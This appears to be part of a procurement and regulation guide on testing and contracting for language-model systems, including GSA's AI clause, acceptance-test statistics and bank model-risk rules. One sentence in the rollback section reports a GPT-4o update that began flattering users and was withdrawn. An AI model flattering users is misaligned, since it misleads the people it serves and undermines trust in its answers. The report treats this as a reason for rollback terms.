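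### Shared testing for government buyers

Many agencies need to know the same things about the same models, so it makes sense to do some of the testing once. When GSA launched its chatbot platform, USAi, in August 2025, it said federal agencies could use it to try and compare several models before buying. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year.

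USAi was free for its first year, but *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reported in September that agencies now pay a platform fee plus their usage costs. In *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (FedScoop, 2026), a GSA official argues that the price is worthwhile because GSA handles acquisition and testing, and spares agencies months of security approval and duplicate pilots. This is a good reason to use USAi to narrow the choice of models, but the benefits agency would still have to test a finished claims system with its own rules and documents.

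In March 2026, GSA signed an agreement with CAISI, NIST's AI testing center, to improve evaluation on the platform. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans for guidelines on assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring them afterwards. Washington Technology's *GSA, NIST partner to craft evaluation standards for AI tools* also describes plans for common benchmarks, checklists and research with federal workers. Neither agency appears to have published these products yet. By November, NIST was calling the center CAISSI, as in its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), so buyers may need to search for the guidelines under both names.

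A second NIST program, launched in July, could eventually suit an agency that has good test cases but few technical staff. Outside organizations can supply a private dataset, and NIST will test leading models on it, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, and language tasks will follow.

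Jamison (2026), in *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*, describes a call from the Department of War and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for software that can run the same government-defined tests on any vendor's model, including new releases. The tests must resist gaming, have clear scoring rules and cover work at several levels of secrecy. The departments also want to find out whether people working with AI do better than either alone. The benefits agency has the same question about its caseworkers, which it can't answer by testing only the drafts.

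The White House said on August 3 that it had finalized a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not release the document or the measures, or say when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Later that month, the contracting-software company samsearch reported that evaluation and procurement rules for national security agencies were due in September and October. It cited only a social-media post, so buyers shouldn't plan around those dates until an official document confirms them.

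### A test that a small buyer can afford

A county office with a few hundred claims a month can't spend 200 hours on grading and may not have access to shared federal services. It might reasonably ask whether to test at all.

A smaller test is cheap. If two officers each spend 15 minutes writing a reference answer for each of 100 claims, that takes 50 hours in total. Grading two bidders' drafts takes another 33 hours. At $50 an hour, the test costs about $4,200.

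Suppose the office handles 200 claims a month, and the test leads it to buy a system that is wrong 4 percent of the time rather than one that is wrong 12 percent of the time. That prevents 16 wrong drafts a month. If reviewers would have caught 60 percent of them and the rest would have cost $400 each, the office saves $2,560 a month and recovers the cost of the test in less than two months. An office with 20 claims a month would need well over a year to recover it. That office would do better to have a caseworker decide every claim independently before opening the draft. If the extra work cancels out the savings from using the system, the office shouldn't buy it.

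A test of 100 claims can identify a bad product, but it can't establish much about a good one. The office can therefore plan for three outcomes. It accepts the product if there are two or fewer errors, rejects it if there are 12 or more, and otherwise awards only a short trial in which officers fully check the next 300 drafts. The table shows how often products of different quality would get each result, using the same 7 percent limit.

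| True error rate | Accept at once | Go to trial | Reject at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 68% | 32% | under 1% |
| 4% | 23% | 77% | under 1% |
| 7% | 3% | 93% | 5% |
| 15% | under 1% | 16% | 84% |

(Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.)

After the trial, the office accepts the product if it made no more than 18 errors across all 400 drafts. The limit is one lower than before because the product has had two chances to pass. With this rule, a product that is wrong 7 percent of the time still has less than a 5 percent chance of acceptance.

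The trial adds less work than it seems to, because caseworkers have to decide the 300 real claims anyway. They should reach their own decision on each before they open the draft, or they may overlook the errors the trial is meant to count. The contract must let the office leave at the end of the trial without paying for the full term.

Neighbouring offices that apply the same state rules can reduce the work further by sharing reference answers. If five offices each spent ten staff hours preparing 20 claims, they would have 100 to share. They would have to remove personal details and agree on how to grade. Each office should still test the product on a few of its own claims, particularly if it uses different forms, because a product that reads one county's forms perfectly may miss a box on another's.

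## Contract terms that hold when the model changes

A product that passes the agency's test in spring may be running on a different model by autumn. Zava (2026) gives a recent example in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 in its place. Customers had 61 days to move. The version had been available for 14 months, while an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award.

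### How a system that passed can fail later

When a model is retired, the buyer at least knows the date, but not whether the replacement will do the job as well. The tools for testing the replacement can be shut down too. OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard, which customers used to run their own tests, to shut down on the same November 30. A buyer that relied on both companies would have had to rebuild its tests while it was trying to use them.

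An update can also arrive without any action by the agency or the integrator. Developers usually sell dated snapshots of a model, and often also offer a general name that points to the newest one. A product that uses the general name changes whenever the developer points that name to a new snapshot. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, and the share of its code that ran as delivered fell from 52 to 10 percent. The second drop was largely due to extra formatting marks that the June version put around its code. A person would ignore them, but a program that receives the code directly would stop working.

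Those snapshots are long obsolete, but newer models also change in ways that matter to buyers. Given the same questions, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra when it lacked the answer.

Quality can fall even when the model stays the same. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes server faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting.

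### What the GSA clause requires

The most detailed US terms on such changes are in GSAR 552.239-7001, a clause in GSA's supplement to the FAR. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not cover a contractor's purely internal use of AI. GSA planned to add it in November to its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue of contracts from which many agencies order.

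The clause is a "class deviation", a policy change that GSA can apply before formal rulemaking. Under a July version of the governing memo, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), contracting officers must include such changes in solicitations issued on or after the effective date. They may add them to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", which normally means the government gives something in return. An agency with a chatbot contract from 2025 may therefore have to bargain for these terms.

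Under the clause, a contractor that plans to replace or discontinue a model must use reasonable efforts to give the government access to the successor while the old model is still running. The overlap should last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. During that time, the agency can run the same claims through both models. But developers choose version numbers for their own reasons, and GSA's March draft did not define "major" or "minor". An agency that depends on the distinction should define it in the order, for example by treating any change of underlying model as major.

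A contractor must also give notice within seven days of identifying a material change that degrades performance or truthfulness. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any harm it found. The seven days start only when the contractor identifies the problem. Suppose the claims system's error rate doubles from 4 to 8 percent on January 1, and the contractor checks accuracy once a quarter. It finds the problem on March 31 and meets the deadline by giving notice on April 7. By then the system has drafted about 32,000 decisions with 1,280 extra errors, and even if reviewers caught 60 percent of those, about 500 have reached claimants.

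The agency can protect itself by measuring accuracy more often, and the clause helps more with this. It lets the government run its own automated benchmarks on the system as deployed and configured for its users, so the contractor can't insist on testing some other version. The contractor must use best efforts to supply the tools. Zava sensibly advises buyers to try the connection during a pilot, before they need it.

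For systems that work in several steps, the contractor must also supply a summary of the actions taken, sources retrieved and models used, as far as the system records them. If the system gives a claimant last year's earnings limit, the summary could show whether the search found an old page or the model misread the current one.

Will reports that the government can suspend use of the model "at any time". This right is strong but expensive to use. In the earlier example, the claims system saved $7.50 a case in handling costs, so going back to manual work for a month would cost the agency $75,000. The agency would also need enough caseworkers to process the claims.

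If the government terminates an order for cause, the contractor is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25 percent of the order's value, or $15,000 on a $60,000 order. The system's errors could cost claimants far more than that, but the cap depends only on the order's value.

None of this sets a required level of accuracy. The contractor must use reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model to put accuracy first and to acknowledge uncertainty. US courts disagree on whether "best efforts" demands more than "reasonable efforts", but neither phrase requires a particular result. As under the Department of Energy's clause, a contractor could comply and still supply an inaccurate system. "Degrades performance" also has no baseline until the agency sets one, and the obvious choice is the acceptance test score.

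### When the integrator does not control the model

Many contractors don't control when a model is retired. If a third party decides to retire it, the clause requires the contractor to tell the agency within five business days of learning of the decision. The contractor must then use best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available.

The 61 days in Anthropic's notice can leave little time for this. If the integrator takes a week to pass the notice on, the agency has 54 days left. Rebuilding the claims system on the new model might take three weeks, and rerunning the agency's test on 400 claims another two, leaving 19 days. If the product failed the test, the integrator would have only five days to fix it before the agency had to start a second two-week test.

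Integrators objected to earlier drafts because of this lack of control. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* dates the first widely discussed draft to March 6, 2026 and reports that GSA postponed it after industry asked for more time to comment. That draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), made the contractor responsible for compliance by any company whose AI it used. GSA published a revised draft in June. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments until August 3 and left open whether a deviation or a formal rule would follow. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) compares the first two versions in detail.

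| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for any AI capability | Contracts in which a language model processes government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Contractor's duty for its suppliers | Responsible for their compliance | Due diligence; pass terms on according to each supplier's role, or obtain attestations | Best efforts to vet them; pass terms on to subcontractors that handle government data |
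| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped at a percentage the contracting officer fills in | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

The June draft also called for 30 days' notice of planned material changes and immediate notice of emergency ones, with a description of any available rollback. The March draft also included the 30- and 15-day overlap, already subject to "reasonable effort". It did not qualify the contractor's duty to provide testing tools in this way, so the final text weakened that duty.

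The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, made the integrators' case most clearly in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It argued that the draft clause assumed contractors own and run their models, when most do neither. An integrator can't make a developer reveal a model's intermediate steps or rewrite its standard terms. The coalition asked for a safe harbor for contractors that fail to comply because a developer refuses to cooperate.

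*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports similar objections from both ends of the supply chain. Palantir, which runs platforms that use other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for how those models behave. Nvidia complained that the terms would bind publishers of downloadable models who never see government data. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), another contractors' association, welcomed several of the June revisions but called the duties on such publishers unworkable.

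These companies have an interest in lighter duties, but they are right on some points. If the government requires integrators to give assurances about training data they have never seen, honest integrators may not bid, and less careful ones may sign because they expect no one to check.

The argument is much weaker when the duty concerns results. An integrator can't guarantee how a developer trained a model, but it can measure how often its own product gets a claim right. It chose the model, and it can keep a second one ready or negotiate better terms with the developer. The agency can do none of this through an integrator's contract. The safe harbor would also favor integrators that chose uncooperative developers, because they would have a better excuse than those that chose carefully. An accuracy requirement for the finished service avoids most of this dispute because it holds the integrator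 responsible only for what it can test.

GSA accepted much of the criticism. It softened the duty to vet suppliers, fixed the cap and dropped the four roles that the June draft had assigned to companies in the supply chain. It also exempted fully open models, whose code and training data are public, from the terms on foreign control. The exemption does not cover models for which only the weights are public. GSA partly went against the criticism on scope, since the final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, also notes that the text includes changes industry groups had sought.

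In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the final terms a significant improvement but warns that officials could still use the accuracy wording to push a political agenda. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objects to the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that people could interpret very differently. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still sees provisions that could keep technology companies out of government work.

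These worries are more serious because the government can test for any factor it chooses and suspend the system at any time. Under the March and June drafts, it also did not have to disclose its benchmarks. It can reasonably keep the test questions secret, but not the standard the system must meet. An agency can protect the contractor from arbitrary suspension, and itself from a vague promise, by stating in the order what counts as an error and how many errors it will accept.

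### Monitoring, new versions and rollback

OMB's M-25-22 calls for contract terms that let agencies regularly monitor and evaluate a system, hold new versions to performance standards, and return to an earlier version if a new one falls short. Together, these terms make passing the acceptance test a condition for every later version.

A developer can roll back a model quickly when it wants to. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days after users complained that the model had begun to flatter them, even though OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good. But an integrator cannot return to a hosted model that the developer has retired. The contract should therefore require the integrator to keep the last approved version available for a fixed period, say 60 days after each change, and to tell the buyer promptly if the developer's schedule makes that impossible.

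Downloadable models have an advantage here because an integrator can keep running the same weights for as long as it likes. In the letter Nvidia submitted to GSA, more than 230 companies said such models also help users avoid dependence on one provider.

### Model clauses in Europe and Australia

The EU's model contractual AI clauses, updated in March 2025, are voluntary templates for public buyers. The full version covers systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter version covers others. The full version follows the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The supplier must ensure that the system meets these requirements, which is a stronger promise than reasonable efforts, and the duty continues after delivery. However, the parties still have to write the accuracy measures and levels into an annex. If they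 left it empty, the buyer would have to argue over what level was "appropriate".

The templates also leave liability, payment and acceptance to the rest of the contract. A buyer who attached them to a vendor's standard terms could end up with detailed accuracy obligations and a clause that excludes almost all compensation if the vendor breaches them.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has published model clauses that distinguish between sellers who use AI while providing another service and sellers who supply an AI system. For the first group, the clauses are mainly meant to ensure that the buyer knows about the AI and can approve or refuse it. This covers cases that a requirement on the product would miss, such as a consultant who uses a language model to grade the agency's test claims. An agency buying an AI system still has to specify the performance it wants.

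Of the three, GSA is the most specific about model changes, the EU places the firmest general duty on the supplier, and Australia gives particular attention to AI inside other services. A buyer could combine their terms but would still have to set the number for the minimum requirement.

### What vendors normally promise

Vendors usually promise much less in their standard commercial terms. In 2025, OpenAI's business terms committed it to providing services that materially matched their documentation, but didn't guarantee that the models' output would be accurate. Anthropic's commercial terms likewise made customers responsible for checking outputs before relying on them. Both companies generally limited their liability to about a year's fees. But they offered to defend business customers against certain copyright claims, so vendors will accept some risks that their customers can't control.

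Cloud companies commonly give customers credits when a service is down. An agency would receive no credit if its chatbot answered every question promptly but gave the wrong earnings limit.

Federal buyers start from a better position because the codified FAR terms for commercial purchases, in clause 52.212-4, include a warranty that the product is fit for the purpose described in the contract. GSA's AI clause also overrides conflicting commercial terms, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. But if the contract describes the purpose only as "drafting benefit decisions", the parties can disagree about whether a system that is wrong 8 percent of the time is fit for it, which a stated error limit of 7 percent would settle. Clause 52.212-4 also generally excludes consequential damages for defects in accepted items unless an express warranty provides for them.

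The buyer may remain responsible to the public even if the vendor has disclaimed liability. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. Claimants of US federal benefits may have less protection. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a disability pensioner asked officials how much he could earn, and they gave him an outdated rule. He lost six months of benefits, and the Supreme Court held that the bad advice did not entitle him to the money. If a chatbot makes the same mistake, the claimant may be unable to recover the loss from either the vendor or the agency.

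The agency probably can't rely on full compensation from the vendor, because the losses could far exceed the fees. The claims system costs $0.50 a case, or $5,000 a month. If its error rate rises from 4 to 12 percent, it produces 800 extra errors a month. Reviewers miss 320 of them, which costs $128,000 a month. A year's fees would cover about two weeks of those losses.

A vendor that accepted unlimited liability on these figures would charge far more or decline to bid. The agency could reasonably ask for a higher cap on severe errors, perhaps backed by insurance. For ordinary errors, terms that end the problem quickly are worth more than a refund. Noticing the problem after one month instead of three would save about $256,000, more than four times the annual fees.

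### A clause for the claims system

The agency can turn its minimum requirement into a short clause that covers later versions as well. The figures below are for illustration, and a lawyer would have to fit the wording to the rest of the contract:

1. A draft is wrong if an officer applying the attached grading rules would have to change the decision, the amount or the documents requested. A second officer will regrade any draft whose grade the contractor disputes.
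2. Before changing the model, its settings, the standing instructions or the search tool, the contractor must give the agency access to the changed system alongside the current one for 30 days. The change may go live only if the new system gets no more than 19 of 400 withheld claims wrong.
3. Each month, officers will grade 200 drafts chosen at random from live work.
4. The service fails for the month if 21 or more of those drafts are wrong. One severe error of a kind listed in the schedule also counts as a failure.
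5. Within five working days of a failure, the contractor must correct the fault or restore the last version that passed. The agency may suspend the service and will pay no fees until a corrected system passes the test in item 2 or the restored version is running. After two failures in six months, the agency may end the contract without charge.
6. The contractor must forward any retirement notice within one working day and supply a product built on the replacement at least 45 days before the old model stops. If it does not, the agency may leave without charge.

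Item 4 allows more errors than a 7 percent limit might suggest, because 7 percent of 200 is only 14. If the agency declared a failure at 15, a system exactly at the limit would fail in more than two months out of five by chance. The higher trigger misses some real problems in the first month but finds most of them within three:

| True error rate | Chance of a failure in one month | Chance of at least one in three months |
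|---|---|---|
| 4% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 7% | 4% | 12% |
| 10% | 44% | 83% |
| 12% | 77% | 99% |

(These figures leave out severe errors, which have their own trigger.)

Grading 200 drafts a month at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours. Counting the corrections caseworkers make in their ordinary work adds no grading time, but it is a poor substitute because reviewers miss 40 percent of the errors. If a caseworker became careless, they would make fewer corrections and the system would appear more accurate.

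Item 2 requires a lot of grading time if the contractor makes many small changes, since each test of 400 drafts takes 67 hours to grade. The agency could exempt handbook updates and let urgent security fixes go live immediately, with a test afterwards. It could also have the contractor combine minor edits into one quarterly release. Exempting everything the contractor calls "minor" would be a mistake, because changing one sentence in the standing instructions can affect every draft. As with the test before award, the schedule should state whether a replacement that fails may be retested on new claims.

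When the monthly sample shows a failure, the agency and the contractor may disagree about the cause. The agency can rerun claims from the original acceptance test through the current system. If the system now gets many of them wrong, something in the product has changed. If it still does well, the incoming work has probably changed, perhaps because the handbook doesn't yet include a new benefit rule. The integrator can fix that without changing the model, and if the contract gives it two days to load new rules, it can't blame the developer for the delay.

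## What supervisors require of banks, insurers and hospitals

The benefits agency can settle its error limit with the contractor. A bank that buys a similar system also has to satisfy a supervisor, an official body that can examine the bank's records and order it to change its practices. The supervisor usually has no power over the company that trained the model, so its rules affect the vendor only through the bank's purchasing.

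A bank remains responsible for the results of a model it did not build. If an examiner asks why the bank trusts the model, it is a poor answer to say that the vendor would not share the information. The bank can get evidence from the vendor, produce its own by testing, or limit the system to work that needs less evidence. For example, it might let a language model summarize complaints for staff who have the letters in front of them, but not decide which complaints to reject.

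### How banks check a model

Banks validate and monitor the models they rely on through a set of rules and practices they call model risk management. These developed around statistical models, such as those that estimate how likely a borrower is to default. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, describes the main parts of model risk management.

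Validators first examine whether the design is sound. For the default model, they would ask whether income and past arrears are sensible predictors, and whether the data include a recession. They then test the model against outcomes. If it gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 3 percent chance of default, about 30 should default. If 60 do, either the model is wrong or conditions have changed. Ongoing monitoring repeats such comparisons as customers, products and markets change.

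The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who understand the model and have enough standing to get it changed. The experts must also be independent enough to be objective, which would rule out a validator whose bonus depends on the launch date.

None of this sets a numerical minimum for the bank. The guidance refers to each bank's own "established performance thresholds", so a bank has to work out its minimum much as the benefits agency did, except that an examiner may ask to see the reasoning.

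The same principles apply to models from vendors, even though the bank may never receive the code, data or method. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor says that a bank still bears the risk of a model it outsources.

### US guidance in late 2026

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in April 2011. It was the main US text until revised guidance, SR 26-2, replaced it on April 17, 2026. A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applications.

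The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticize a bank just for not following it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the regulators would issue a request for information to the industry about generative AI "in the near future". In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. Meanwhile, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that regulators had signaled they would look more closely at banks' use of AI.

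The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4 with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the agency's new term for AI, taken from a recent executive order. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that the framework sets no expectations for banks, and that the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it. The framework is still worth reading for banks because it shows what examiners may ask.

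State regulators supervise about 79 percent of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the questions, document requests and risk tiers that the regulators' umbrella group published in September.

In September the regulators also proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on third parties, and they are taking comments until December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that banks would remain liable for what suppliers do on their behalf. But if a financial technology company could not share some information, a bank could decide that other factors made up for it. A bank buying a language model would probably want to argue that the bank's own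 test results made up for missing information.

### Britain, Singapore and the European Union

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority set out its expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, which took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital. The US guidance defines a model as producing "quantitative estimates", but the British definition also covers qualitative output, so a system that drafts text can fall within it. The authority expects a bank to satisfy itself that a vendor's model meets the bank's own validation standards, and to make a named senior manager responsible for its whole model risk management framework.

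Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued AI-specific guidelines on October 7, 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms are accountable for AI in their services even when someone else built or runs it.

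Singapore's rules take effect in stages. Those on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 7, 2027, and those on controls over each AI system's life cycle apply a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Under the 2025 draft of those controls, firms were to detect drift, be able to switch a system off, and validate it again after significant changes, as Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth* describes. Banks that want practical help sooner can use two handbooks from March 2026, one specifically on guardrails for generative AI, which Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* summarizes. More guidance on AI agents may follow a consultation in 2027, according to Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's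 financial sector*.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets requirements for firms' contracts with technology suppliers. It binds most financial firms directly and covers all kinds of technology services. Firms must keep a register of these contracts. For services that support a critical or important function, they also need an exit plan, rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and "precise quantitative and qualitative performance targets" in the contract.

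| Rules | Force | Language models | Main demand on a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | Non-binding | Excluded | Validate and monitor vendor models (other kinds of AI) |
| UK, SS1/23 | Supervisory expectation | Can fall within the definition | Hold vendor models to the bank's own standards |
| Singapore, MAS guidelines | Supervisory expectation, from October 2027 | Included | Manage the risks of third-party AI |
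| EU, DORA | Law | Included when bought as a technology service | Put targets, audit rights and an exit plan in the contract |

DORA comes closest to requiring a numerical performance target, but it lets the parties choose the target. A contract that promised 99.9 percent uptime would contain a precise quantitative target even if it never mentioned wrong answers, so a bank that wants an accuracy target has to ask for one.

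### A bank buys a system to draft suspicious-activity reports

US banks must report transactions that may involve money laundering or other crimes, generally within 30 days of detecting them. Each report includes a narrative that explains who did what and why it looks suspicious. In an example with invented figures, a bank files 400 reports a month and wants a language model to draft each narrative from the investigator's case file. Each draft saves 50 minutes, for a total of about 333 hours a month.

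In April the regulators also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used for anti-money-laundering work. So neither the general guidance nor any specialized guidance covers how the bank should validate this purchase. The bank can still use the validation method, because its four parts apply fairly well to a model whose weights and training data the bank will never see.

| Part of validation | What the bank can do | What it still can't find out |
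|---|---|---|
| Soundness of design | Examine the search, template and checks around the model; try a second model on the same cases | What the developer trained on, and why the model associates one pattern with another |
| Testing against outcomes | Grade drafts of closed cases against the files | Whether the reports help the police |
| Monitoring | Grade a random sample each month and rerun a fixed set of cases | What the developer changed when results shift |
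| Independent challenge | Have experts outside the investigations team choose cases, with power to stop the launch | Whether the developer found faults it hasn't published |

The bank can learn most from grading drafts. Two investigators list the facts that a good report on each closed case must include, such as amounts, dates, accounts and links between people. If each case has 12 such facts and the system includes 98 percent of them, 22 percent of drafts will lack at least one, assuming it misses each fact independently. The bank should therefore set a minimum for the share of drafts that include every fact, and use the share of facts included only to diagnose problems.

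Inventing a transaction is worse than omitting one, because the bank would be making a false statement to the government about its own customer. If 300 test drafts contain no invented transactions, the true rate is probably below 1 percent, which could still mean up to four drafts a month with invented transactions. Ordinary software can reduce this risk by checking every amount, date and account number in the draft against the case file. It can't tell whether the draft falsely connects two real payments, so an investigator still has to read the narrative.

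The bank can also test for bias without seeing the training data. It takes 100 cases in which the customer's nationality is irrelevant, changes only the nationality, and has investigators compare how suspicious the drafts from the original and changed files sound. It should also compare two drafts from each unchanged file, since a model's wording varies even when the file is the same. If investigators see a difference in 9 of the changed pairs and 8 of the unchanged ones, there is little sign of bias. If the figures are 25 and 8, the bank has found a serious fault, although it can't tell what in the training caused it.

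Testing against real outcomes is harder because a bank rarely learns what happened to a report after filing it. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, law enforcement followed up on a median of only 4 percent of reports. A report that got no follow-up may still have been good, so the bank has to use the investigators' grades in place of the outcome.

The bank can best handle some of the remaining uncertainty by limiting how it uses the system. The OCC (2026) tells examiners that a simple agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. This favours the bank's purchase as long as the system only drafts. If investigators read the draft before deciding whether to file, a calm summary could lead them to drop a case they would have reported after reading the full file. The bank can require investigators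 to decide before they read the draft, and give the system no permission to file anything.

The bank should also get the vendor to promise not to keep or train on the case files. US law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report about them, and tightly restricts who else may know. Testing can't show whether the vendor honors this promise, so the bank has to rely on the contract and an outside audit. The secrecy rules also make it hard for banks to pool real cases for a shared test. The proposed third-party guidance would let banks work together on checking suppliers, but they would probably need to test with invented cases.

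### Whether validation rules fit language models

Banks complain that regulators designed these methods for a different kind of model. A model that predicts loan defaults has a few dozen inputs, a stated theory and a forecast that later proves right or wrong. A language model has none of these in a form that a validator can examine. It may also change before a long validation is complete. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, asked the government in October to clarify how the model-risk and third-party guidance applied to AI, and to balance controls against the benefits of adopting it.

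American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the April exclusion for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have a duty to deal with the risks despite the exclusion. The footnote supports this reading because it tells banks to use their existing governance to guide controls on anything the guidance doesn't cover.

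The OCC gave a fuller answer in its November framework. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that some of the old principles may be "instructive" for generative AI, but banks may adapt them. The extent, frequency and independence of validation can depend on the consequences of failure, the pace of change, the randomness of the output, and reliance on models that a vendor keeps updating. Monitoring may need to cover rare but harmful events as well as average performance.

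The banks are largely right about soundness of design, because nobody can list the assumptions inside a language model as a validator would for a model that predicts loan defaults. Even the April guidance says that for some models it may be more practical to compare results with another model than to evaluate the theory. But the complaint is much weaker against testing and monitoring. A bank can grade a draft against a case file without a theory of how the model works, and can repeat the test whenever the vendor changes something.

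The OCC's framework recommends sensible methods but gives a cautious bank little certainty. Almost everything in it is something a bank "may" do, so a bank cannot prove it did enough by completing a list of steps. A large bank with its own validators can manage that uncertainty, but a community bank may find it easier to buy only systems whose output its staff can check completely.

### Insurance

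US states regulate insurance, and their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers*, which each state can issue as its own. About half had done so by late 2025. Under the bulletin, insurers' decisions must still comply with insurance law, whatever tools they use to make them. The bulletin calls for a written AI program that includes testing for errors and unfair discrimination. For bought systems, it calls for insurers to investigate the vendor and, where appropriate, secure audit rights and the vendor's promise to cooperate with regulators.

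Regulators may have little interest in the accuracy figure a vendor uses to sell a system. Suppose a fraud detector catches 90 percent of fraudulent insurance claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones. If 100 claims in 10,000 are fraudulent, it flags 90 of those and 495 honest ones, so about 85 percent of the claims it delays are honest. The insurer needs a limit on the number of honest claims flagged and on how long they are delayed, because claims-handling laws forbid unfair delay.

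The regulators have also written an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questionnaires for examining insurers, which 12 states agreed to pilot in 2026. The questionnaires cover how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that use, which systems are high-risk and what data they use, but there is no pass mark. An insurer that can't get the answers from its vendor will have to explain why to an examiner.

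Colorado came closer to a numerical rule in a 2023 draft on life insurance. An insurer would have had to do more testing if approval rates differed between racial groups by at least five percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. This threshold concerns fairness, so a system could stay below it and still be wrong about many applicants.

### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be accurate. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, or decide who is eligible for public benefits. A European version of the benefits agency's claims system would probably count as high-risk. The bank's report-drafting system probably wouldn't, and the Act exempts fraud detection from its credit assessment category.

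Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its life. Robustness means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must state the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use.

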